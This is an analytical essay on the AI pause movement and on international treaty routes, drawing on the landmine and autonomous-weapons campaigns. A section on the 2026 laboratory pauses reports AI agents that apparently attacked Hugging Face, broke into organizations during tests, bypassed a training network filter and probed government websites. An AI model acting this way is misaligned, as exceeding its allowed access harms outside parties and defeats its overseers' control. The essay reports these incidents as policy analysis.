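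Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of these groups, asked in Fortune how long people who spread panic about AI could expect to avoid responsibility for the results. She thinks talk of imminent extinction can radicalize young and anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that people should not confuse groups that ask for regulation with groups that want to destroy technology. He added that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise sees peaceful organizing as a way "to give people something other than violence to do".

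One arrest is too little evidence to tell whether the movement restrains such people or produces them. But Weiss-Blatt has identified a problem that the landmine campaign never had. Some pause activists come close to saying that AI companies are about to kill everyone on Earth, which nobody claimed about mine manufacturers, and a listener may conclude that any means of stopping the companies would be justified. Pause groups therefore have to explain why violence would fail, as well as say that it is wrong. Killing an executive would leave the other laboratories running and make it easy for governments to treat every protester as a threat.

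PauseAI lists an association with violence among the ways its movement could fail, and says the result would be "catastrophic" unless it reacts fast. It has made nonviolence a fixed rule, explains the strategic reasons to members, and says it will publicly break with anyone who advocates violence. Elmore says that she expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans to break the law, and that her group vets its volunteers. These measures work on people who want a role, but have much less effect on a stranger who joins an open chat server and posts 34 messages in two years.

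### Whether radicals help moderates

Stop AI's blockades could still help PauseAI through the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group whose tactics and demands varied in how radical they were. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not produce the effect.

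If this applies to AI, PauseAI gains nothing from Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban, but it may gain something from Stop AI's disruptive tactics, such as chaining OpenAI's door.

Researchers surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth. A UN climate summit took place in the same month, so the blockades may not account for all of this small rise. Similarly, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a research group, told Transformer that Insulate Britain annoyed the public by blocking major roads but made home insulation a much more prominent issue, and that moderate groups were then able to win policy changes.

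Violence probably has a different effect. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied American protests in the 1960s and estimated that violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points in 1968, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. This is compatible with the finding by Simpson and his colleagues, because they measured support for a moderate organization and Wasow measured votes. People who watch a fire on the news may simply turn against the cause, even though they can easily prefer the gentler of two groups when they read a clear description of both.

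The effect also depends on the public being able to tell the moderate group from the radical one, because the moderate group benefits from the contrast. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have confusingly similar names, and after the attack on Altman's home, Elmore answered questions about a man who had posted on a server her organization did not run.

### What earlier protests achieved

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests himself, looked for cases in which people had restrained a technology despite commercial or military pressure to continue. For each one he estimated how much protest had raised the chance of the outcome:

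Effect of protest = P(outcome with protest) − P(outcome without protest)

Harrison first calculated the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of an outcome without protest from 100%. He corrected this definition after a reader pointed out that it overstated the effect, because an event that happened may not have been certain. Under the corrected definition, if a treaty had a 20% chance without protest, an effect of 5 to 15 points means that protest raised the chance to between 25% and 35%.

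| Outcome | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard cancels a test flight for solar geoengineering | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| A British team cancels a geoengineering experiment, 2012 | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
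| Countries ban CFCs at home, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties follow Reagan's change of course | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Governments tighten the international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

These estimates are rough guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on most cases, and he chose technologies that people had restrained, so his sample leaves out the many protests that failed. He also counted open letters as protest. The Harvard flight, which received one of his highest estimates, was called off after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, published a letter. That kind of pressure looks more like the landmine campaign than like a march on OpenAI.

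Harrison's numbers are nevertheless discouraging for a movement that wants a treaty. He thinks protest did more to change Reagan's position than to produce the arms treaties that followed, and more for national bans on CFCs than for the international rules. Several governments must agree to an international treaty, and protesters usually influence only their own. He told a reader that AI protests could more plausibly raise awareness than win a pause, because few powerful politicians supported one.

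Readers also objected that the comparison makes AI protesters' prospects look better than they are. One reader argued that none of these movements had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that politicians see AI as essential to national competitiveness, much as they once saw railways. He thought campaigners would first need a scientific consensus on the danger of AI, like the one on CFCs.

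Harrison replied that the earlier opponents also had plenty of money. A 2010 decision to keep Germany's nuclear plants open longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies, and biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. His reply has since become weaker. In August 2025 a single network of pro-AI political funds, Leading the Future, launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer. No AI company has yet spent tens of billions on lobbying, but the critic was right about how much they could spend.

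Another reader pointed out that people restrained most of these technologies only after they had started using them, and that the same delay with superintelligence could be fatal. Geoengineering is a better precedent in this respect, because opponents stopped experiments before anyone deployed the technology. But university teams ran those experiments and had little to lose. Harrison preferred the comparison with genetically modified crops, because companies expected large profits from them and campaigners had no disaster to point to. European opponents of the crops talked about injustice more than risk, and named the companies they blamed.

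Protesters can also win unwise policies. Germany gave up nuclear power, a low-carbon source of electricity, and some of Harrison's readers thought the campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had been wrong. The writer Anton Leicht fears a similar result for AI, and warned in his newsletter that a mass movement would probably fall for simple slogans and push for misguided policies. PauseAI answers that somebody will organize public anger about AI anyway, and that a group focused on catastrophe is better than the alternatives. That is a reasonable argument for PauseAI's existence, but it doesn't show that PauseAI could keep control of a much larger crowd.

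### Testing the surge theory on 2026

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was close to the event PauseAI had been waiting for. OpenAI itself called it a warning. If the Englers' theory worked as PauseAI hoped, the autumn protests should have been far larger than the spring protests.

Turnout at AI protests in San Francisco went from nearly 200 people in March to 150 or fewer in November, and in London from about 300 in February to "hundreds". By comparison, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington less than six weeks after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

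Supporters of the theory can explain this in two ways. The event may have been too mild, since a breached server frightens security specialists more than it frightens parents. Or the movement may not have been ready. PauseAI spent the summer worrying that its money would run out in October, whereas local groups had been fighting nuclear plants for years before Three Mile Island.

Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory very hard to disprove, because when few people join after an event, anyone can say that the event was too small or the organization too weak. PauseAI could make the theory testable by stating in advance what sort of incident it expects to bring people in and how many new volunteers would count as a surge.

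Harrison's cases suggest that the size of a disaster matters less than people might expect. Two of the events that turned Europeans against genetically modified crops were the cloning of Dolly the sheep and the outbreak of mad cow disease, neither of which involved a modified crop. Both made people suspicious of what scientists and food companies were doing to animals and food. An AI event could similarly turn the public against AI without proving anything about superintelligence, provided that it upset people who had never thought about AI before.

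The strongest visible reaction in 2026 may have come from inside the industry. According to NDTV, more than 1,000 researchers at leading laboratories had signed a letter by August warning that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The letter had several times as many signatories as any pause march has had participants.

### What caused the laboratories' pauses

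Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, something protesters had demanded for years. The timing suggests the companies were responding to their own accidents.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during security tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

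In September OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

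The companies' choice of what to suspend also fits this explanation. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations after they went wrong, and OpenAI suspended tool use after its agents misused their tools. A company giving in to protesters would more likely have offered what they asked for. In March, protesters wanted Amodei to commit publicly to a pause, and in September 2025, Trazzi wanted a promise to pause if rivals did too.

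Protest could still have had an indirect effect, perhaps by making some employees more willing to argue for a halt after the accidents. Companies rarely admit that demonstrators influenced them, so their silence is only weak evidence against such an effect. But the accidents explain the pauses well enough on their own, and a pause group that claimed credit would need a witness from inside one of the companies.

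OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. The protesters had asked for something different. PauseAI wants an international agency to approve large training runs before they start. For pause groups that autumn, an outside check of the safeguards before training resumed was therefore a more useful demand than another call to stop.

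## Sponsor states and the choice of negotiating forum

Protesters can demand outside checks on an AI laboratory's training runs, but only governments can create an agency to carry them out. One government, the sponsor state, has to convene and lead the talks by inviting the others, circulating a draft and proposing rules for settling disagreements. Canada did this for the landmine campaign. Stop Killer Robots has never had a sponsor state and has spent most of its thirteen years in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus.

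### How Canada got around the deadlock on landmines

CCW members met in Vienna in September 1995 to strengthen the convention's rules on mines but failed to agree. They met again in Geneva in 1996 and that May adopted a revised protocol that restricted antipersonnel mines but did not ban them. Armies could still lay mines that destroyed themselves after a set time, or ordinary mines inside marked and guarded areas, and states could delay some of the changes for nine years.

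Campaigners used these meetings to find out which governments supported a ban. They published lists of supporters and objectors, and met sympathetic diplomats between official sessions. By May 1996 about 40 governments said they wanted a ban. They could not get one in a body where Russia and China had to agree, but they could meet elsewhere.

Canada invited governments to Ottawa for three days in October 1996. Those that endorsed a declaration in favour of a landmine ban could take part fully, and the rest could only observe. Fifty endorsed it and 24 came as observers, so officials who wanted to slow things down had no say. On the last day Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited everyone to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. The campaigners stood and applauded, but some diplomats were furious, because Axworthy had warned the campaign's leaders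 and the ICRC but not most of the governments in the hall.

That December the UN General Assembly voted 156 to none, with 10 abstentions, to urge governments to pursue a ban vigorously, but the resolution did not specify a negotiating forum. The United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent body in Geneva that includes Russia and China and also works by consensus. The Conference never started negotiations on mines, so by the summer of 1997 the Ottawa process was the only option for a government that wanted a treaty soon.

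Austria wrote the first draft of the landmine ban treaty. Governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and in Bonn in April they argued about how to check compliance. In June, 97 of them signed a declaration in Brussels promising to finish the treaty by December. Campaigners commented on the drafts and held their own conferences in mined countries. Mozambique announced a national ban at the conference in Maputo.

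About 90 states negotiated the final text in Oslo in September, and only those that had signed the Brussels declaration could vote. Delegates sought consensus first, but a two-thirds majority could decide if that failed. With 90 states voting, opponents would have needed 31 votes to block a proposal that one state could have blocked at the CCW.

The United States joined the talks late. It wanted to keep its anti-personnel mines in Korea and those it packed with anti-tank mines, delay some of its obligations for nine years, and be free to leave the treaty during a war. It could have held up the text at the CCW until it got its way, but in Oslo it needed votes, and it still did not have them after an extra day of lobbying. American delegates withdrew their proposals on 17 September, and the conference adopted the treaty the next day.

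Campaigners attended the Oslo meetings as official observers and could speak, whereas the only NGOs in the room at the 1995 conference had been those that governments included in their delegations. At Oslo, campaigners pressed delegates to accept no exceptions and no reservations. Article 19 of the treaty does forbid reservations, so a state cannot join and exempt itself from particular clauses. In the weeks before the signing ceremony, campaigners lobbied governments that were still undecided. Japan, which had sided with the United States, changed its position and was among the 122 states that signed in December, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech.

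Canada could go ahead without the United States, Russia and China because most of what the treaty promised did not depend on them. Cambodia could clear its fields and Belgium could destroy its stocks whether or not Washington signed. Few governments thought that giving up mines would leave them helpless against a neighbour that kept them. (Finland, with its long Russian border, did think so, and stayed out until 2012.)

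### Stop Killer Robots in Geneva and New York

Stop Killer Robots got its issue onto the CCW's agenda within a year of its launch, but progress was slow after that. CCW members agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. At their 2021 review conference, many wanted to start negotiating, but the conference only extended the talks. In 2023, members told their group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

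Supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led the resolutions:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report on governments' views |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the CCW's discussions, with negotiations in view |
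| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | A move to negotiations in the CCW |

(The First Committee handles disarmament. Every UN member belongs to it, and it votes before the full Assembly does.)

Support has held steady while the requests became bolder, which is an achievement. But the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the last two. In October 2026 only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted with it, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, Beatrice Fihn's group, which wants a treaty.

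These resolutions left the decision to the CCW. The Assembly could instead have called a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for nuclear weapons in December 2016, when 113 states voted in favour and 35 against. Austria came closest to acting as a sponsor in April 2024, when it hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that drew delegates from 144 states. The conference closely resembled the meetings that prepared the landmine treaty, but it ended without anyone setting a date to sign a treaty.

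### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was to consider two proposals. Austria, Brazil and the five other governments that had called for formal negotiations wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within a year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

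Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put all of its operative wording in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes what happened next:

- On Friday afternoon a new text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain.
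- During the night this shrank to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Some news reports gave the new verb as "develop". Russia's chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorized him to accept any negotiations. Diplomats accused the Russians of deliberate obstruction but thought the Americans were seeking wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's coverage. The report lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the other opponents of binding law, but also says European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. Some governments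 may have been open to a protocol while preferring something weaker.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, welcomed the outcome, saying that after more than ten years of discussion the CCW had agreed to launch the "elaboration of an international instrument". He told AFP that the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to a binding one was "still open" (*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, News, 2026). She urged governments to start work that Monday (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

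Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". States accepted one, and the coalition said it "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". The coalition's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology.

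Thöni has a point about the wording, since diplomats often use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty. In 2019, on Russia's proposal, the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the convention five years later. Asking for an instrument is also a small advance on 2023, when CCW members asked only for elements of one. But unlike the cybercrime mandate, the CCW's new mandate doesn't name a convention as its goal. Russia and the United States can block agreement before 2028 just by continuing to object, so the campaigners' low expectations seem justified.

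The deadline may also help supporters, because the CCW's defenders will find it harder to ask for patience if it produces nothing by 2028. The weak mine protocol of May 1996 similarly gave governments a reason to look elsewhere, and Canada's invitation followed five months later. Løvold thinks governments should leave the CCW now. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), which is also based on The Guardian's coverage, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years on a mandate.

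### Whether the campaign copied the wrong model

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer predicted this kind of trouble in 2020. They argued that Stop Killer Robots had modelled itself on earlier successes although its issue was quite different. Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the specialist group that first raised the alarm, so this was criticism from a friend. They compared autonomous weapons with two weapons that states had banned:

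| | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A recognizable device | A recognizable device | A function that engineers can add to many weapons |
| Typical injury | Lost limbs | Lost sight | None of its own |
| Rule of war that the weapon breaks | Distinguish civilians from soldiers | Cause no unnecessary suffering | Not necessarily either |
| Leading governments | Canada | Sweden and France | None by 2020 |
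| Forum | Outside the UN, with voting | CCW, by consensus | CCW, by consensus |
| Result | Ban in 1997 | Ban in 1995 | No treaty by November 2026 |

The ban on blinding lasers is a less famous but perhaps more useful precedent, because states adopted it under the same consensus rule that has stopped a treaty on autonomous weapons. Public campaigning played only a small part. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the medical, technical and legal questions, and used the results to persuade governments in private. The United States initially opposed a ban but came to lead the support for one, and it got the narrow definition it wanted. A consensus forum can therefore produce a ban if the strongest opponent changes position.

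Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to argue mainly from human dignity. They reasoned that better software might one day distinguish civilians from soldiers, but could not make it acceptable for a machine to decide to kill. They also expected this argument to move the public more. Their reasoning is sound, but the experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka is evidence against their expectation, since accuracy swayed people most.

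They also wanted the campaign to demand a legal duty to keep weapons under human control, rather than a ban on a whole category of weapons. This advice has proved sound, since governments have built their draft rules around human judgement and control, and even opponents of a treaty accepted the principle in September 2026. Russia still refused to negotiate two months later. By then the demand fitted the technology much better than it had in 2013, so a badly chosen demand cannot be the main reason for the refusal.

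Their last proposal was to stay in the CCW and change how it makes decisions. The convention does not strictly require consensus, so members could in theory vote. But Russia had blocked even an agenda and was unlikely to help abolish its own veto. A CCW protocol also binds only the states that accept it, so a majority that outvoted Russia and the United States would end up with a treaty that neither had joined, the same result as negotiating outside the CCW.

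In 2020 Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early to move talks to another forum, since only 30 states supported a ban on killer robots and no government had come forward to lead. More than 100 states now want new law. Low support was not a strong reason to wait even then, because by their own account only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster munitions when Norway invited governments to Oslo in 2006, and that treaty was ready about 18 months later. The lack of a lead government better explains the delay. Seven governments sponsored the November proposal, but none of them appears to have offered to host talks elsewhere when it failed.

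### Why a vote cannot produce an AI pause

A sponsor state like Canada, which led the landmine treaty process, would not be enough for an AI pause. The landmine treaty could begin with whichever states were willing, but a pause has to cover the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Either country can block a pause in any forum, whatever the voting rules, by declining to join.

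The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty shows that changing forums can get a treaty adopted without bringing it into force. India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and thirty years later several still have not, including the United States and China.

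The CCW would be an even worse place to discuss frontier AI. Russia has no company near the frontier, so a pause might work for some time without it, but under a consensus rule Russia could block the agreement or demand concessions in exchange for its consent.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A direct deal would include the right states, and there is a good precedent for negotiating in a small group. In July 1963, after years of fruitless talks in Geneva, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed within two weeks to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They then invited all other states to sign. MIRI's draft treaty likewise assumes that the United States and China would lead, and Fournes wants activists to ask Trump and Xi for a pause.

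Trump and Xi have at least begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a safety channel and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Axios described a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters.

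The American term "super intelligence" could mislead campaigners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent uses "SI" for what most people call AI, including systems that help armies make decisions today. An American promise about "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence as pause groups define it.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, and a few days after the Stop the AI Race rallies. They talked for about an hour. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ:

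- Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
- Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. This comes from Chinese state media, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
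- Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).
- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has the leaders agreeing on "minimum guardrails", a phrase missing from Bessent's more specific account. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

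None of these accounts mentions a limit on training. The military promise, if both sides keep it, goes further than the one Xi made with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent announced it in a television interview and did not explain what counts as a major operation or how either side would check the other's compliance. The leaders can put a commitment in writing when they want to, as Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did at the same summit with a joint declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a Russian state media summary, lists the declaration's other subjects without mentioning AI.

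The promise did not help the campaign against killer robots either. According to Antena 3, American delegates in Geneva said that same week that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons, but the delegates still would not accept a binding treaty. Governments can use a private understanding between two leaders as an excuse to avoid a public rule.

Both governments also still treat AI as a contest. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A pause would require his government to stop trying to extend that lead, at least by training larger models.

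Campaigners have little access to such talks. They could argue with a delegate over lunch in Oslo but could not get near the meeting in Shenzhen. The arrangement may also depend on Trump and Xi personally, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

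### What middle powers could offer

Middle powers, countries such as Canada, Britain or Japan that have influence but cannot dictate to the largest states, could host the talks. Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but took on no obligations to prevent it. Later hosts chose other themes. By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking more about investment, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The host changes with each summit, so no one holds governments to a deadline as Axworthy did in the landmine talks.

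A middle power could also write a text that the great powers later take over. Ireland began pressing at the UN for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted its resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with each other, and it opened for signature in 1968. Ireland was useful because it had no nuclear weapons to protect. But the process took ten years, which is longer than pause groups think they have.

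Starting with a treaty among willing countries looks easier, and the Council of Europe has already produced one. Its convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all signed. But it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. That research includes training larger models, so the convention covers little of what a pause would stop.

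A more forceful club could refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries that kept training larger models. The Dutch government already restricts what ASML can sell to China, though with strong American encouragement. Withholding exports from the United States would be much harder, since Taiwan depends on it for defence and ASML's machines contain American parts. China would also have to believe that the club wanted a pause and was not helping the Americans stay ahead. China is also trying to rely less on foreign chips. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy, although he thinks Chinese chips are many years behind.

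For now, middle powers are probably more useful as hosts and drafters than as enforcers. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has good relations with the United States and China, and in 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from both countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Switzerland is another, though its diplomats have just spent a week dealing with Russia's determined efforts to stop a treaty.

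### UN channels

All UN member states can take part in General Assembly discussions of AI, including those that would be affected by an AI race they cannot influence. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by the United States on safe AI and one proposed by China on helping poorer countries use the technology, both without a vote. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI.

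The Security Council can bind every state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. It therefore could not impose an agreement on Washington or Beijing, though it could reinforce one they had already made, for instance by ordering other countries not to host training runs for companies trying to escape the limits.

The scientific panel may be useful to pause groups even though it has no power. The ICRC's meetings on blinding lasers had none either, but they gave governments a shared set of facts before anyone asked them to sign an agreement. A panel with American and Chinese members could do the same for a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone, such as which signs during training would justify stopping. American officials who distrust the UN would be more receptive to the panel's findings if scientists from American laboratories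 had helped write them.

| Route | Main advantage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Includes the states that a pause must bind | Each wants to lead, and campaigners have no seat |
| Middle powers | Can start early, host talks and supply a draft | Have little power over Washington |
| UN General Assembly | Includes everyone, and no state has a veto | Cannot bind states that stay out |
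| UN Security Council | Can bind every state | Five states have a veto |
| CCW | Has experience with weapons law | Any member can block, and it deals only with weapons |

A pause group can pursue more than one of these at once. A middle power could draft a text with help from scientists while activists press Washington to raise it with Beijing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A modest request for that meeting would be for each government to notify the other before a company in its country starts a training run above an agreed number of FLOP. Notification would not stop any training, but it would make the two governments agree on what to count, which they would need to do before agreeing on a limit.

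## Keeping a ban when some states stay out or leave

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying, and both would have to deal with countries that refused to join or later left. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have faced these problems since it came into force in 1999. Nearly all have complied, although the treaty has no inspectorate and sets no penalties for cheating. But in 2025 and 2026, five countries that border Russia became the first to leave, so that they could have mines again.

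### What the Landmine Monitor records

Each member reports to the UN every year on its own stocks and minefields. If members suspect another member of cheating, a majority can vote to send a fact-finding mission. Campaigners did not want to depend on governments for information, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published the Landmine Monitor every year since 1999. Its researchers have no right to enter army bases and rely on casualty records, official statements, photographs and contacts in mined countries. The 2026 edition cites open-source researchers who worked out where images from Iran were taken. They found signs that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated areas that March, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, and the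 United States never joined it.

Members have mostly done what they promised. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarizes the Monitor's new edition, reports that 157 of the 162 members say they have no stockpiled antipersonnel mines, and that members have destroyed more than 55 million. Croatia finished clearing its land in March 2026. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks they should have destroyed. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign and contributes to the Monitor, so neither is neutral, but the Monitor regularly publishes figures that make the treaty look bad.

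Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that the yearly total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again. Of the casualties whose status was known, 84% were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

About half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it lay mines widely. Syria's total rose by more than half, mainly because people returned to mined land after the Assad government fell. A researcher for the Monitor calls this "a post-war crisis" in the Los Angeles Times article *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties can rise even where armies are laying fewer mines, and a ban on new mines does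 little for people who return home until someone clears the old ones.

Fifteen countries outside the treaty make antipersonnel mines or keep the option to do so. India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them. The Monitor also reports recent use by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia. Armed groups cannot join a treaty between states, yet they make many of the improvised mines that go off when a victim disturbs them. These mines caused 1,530 casualties in 2025, more than any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*.

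### Whether the treaty changed what states did

States can have a good record of complying with a treaty even if it does little to change their behavior. In a 1996 article, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that governments mostly sign treaties that require what they would have done anyway. They defined the depth of cooperation as the difference between what a state does under a treaty and what it would have done without one. A government that had already decided its mines were obsolete could destroy them all and comply fully with the treaty without adding any depth.

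This selection argument fits much of the landmine case. Countries with the greatest military need for mines, or the largest stocks, tended to stay out of the treaty, and many members had never made mines. Armies were also finding alternatives to mines.

Adam Bower's study of American landmine policy offers the best reply to the selection argument, which can explain members' good behaviour by saying that the states that join a treaty are those already inclined to follow it. The study described the United States moving closer to a treaty it had refused to sign, and selection cannot explain why a non-member would change its behaviour.

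The American record offers some evidence for both sides. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have caused that. Its later restrictions support Bower more strongly, but they did not last. When Washington decided to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, survivors joined a protest at a treaty conference in Cambodia, pictured in Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). The Trump administration reversed limits on American mine use in 2025.

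The destroyed stockpiles also matter more than the selection argument implies. An army that no longer wants its mines can leave them in a warehouse, and a later government may use them. The treaty gave each member four years to destroy its stocks. Finland and Poland each destroyed about a million mines, and now that they want mines again, they have to make new ones. Finland does not expect to start production until 2028. Even if these governments gave up little when they joined, the treaty made it slower and more expensive for them to rearm with mines.

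### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members before the five left. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now has 162.

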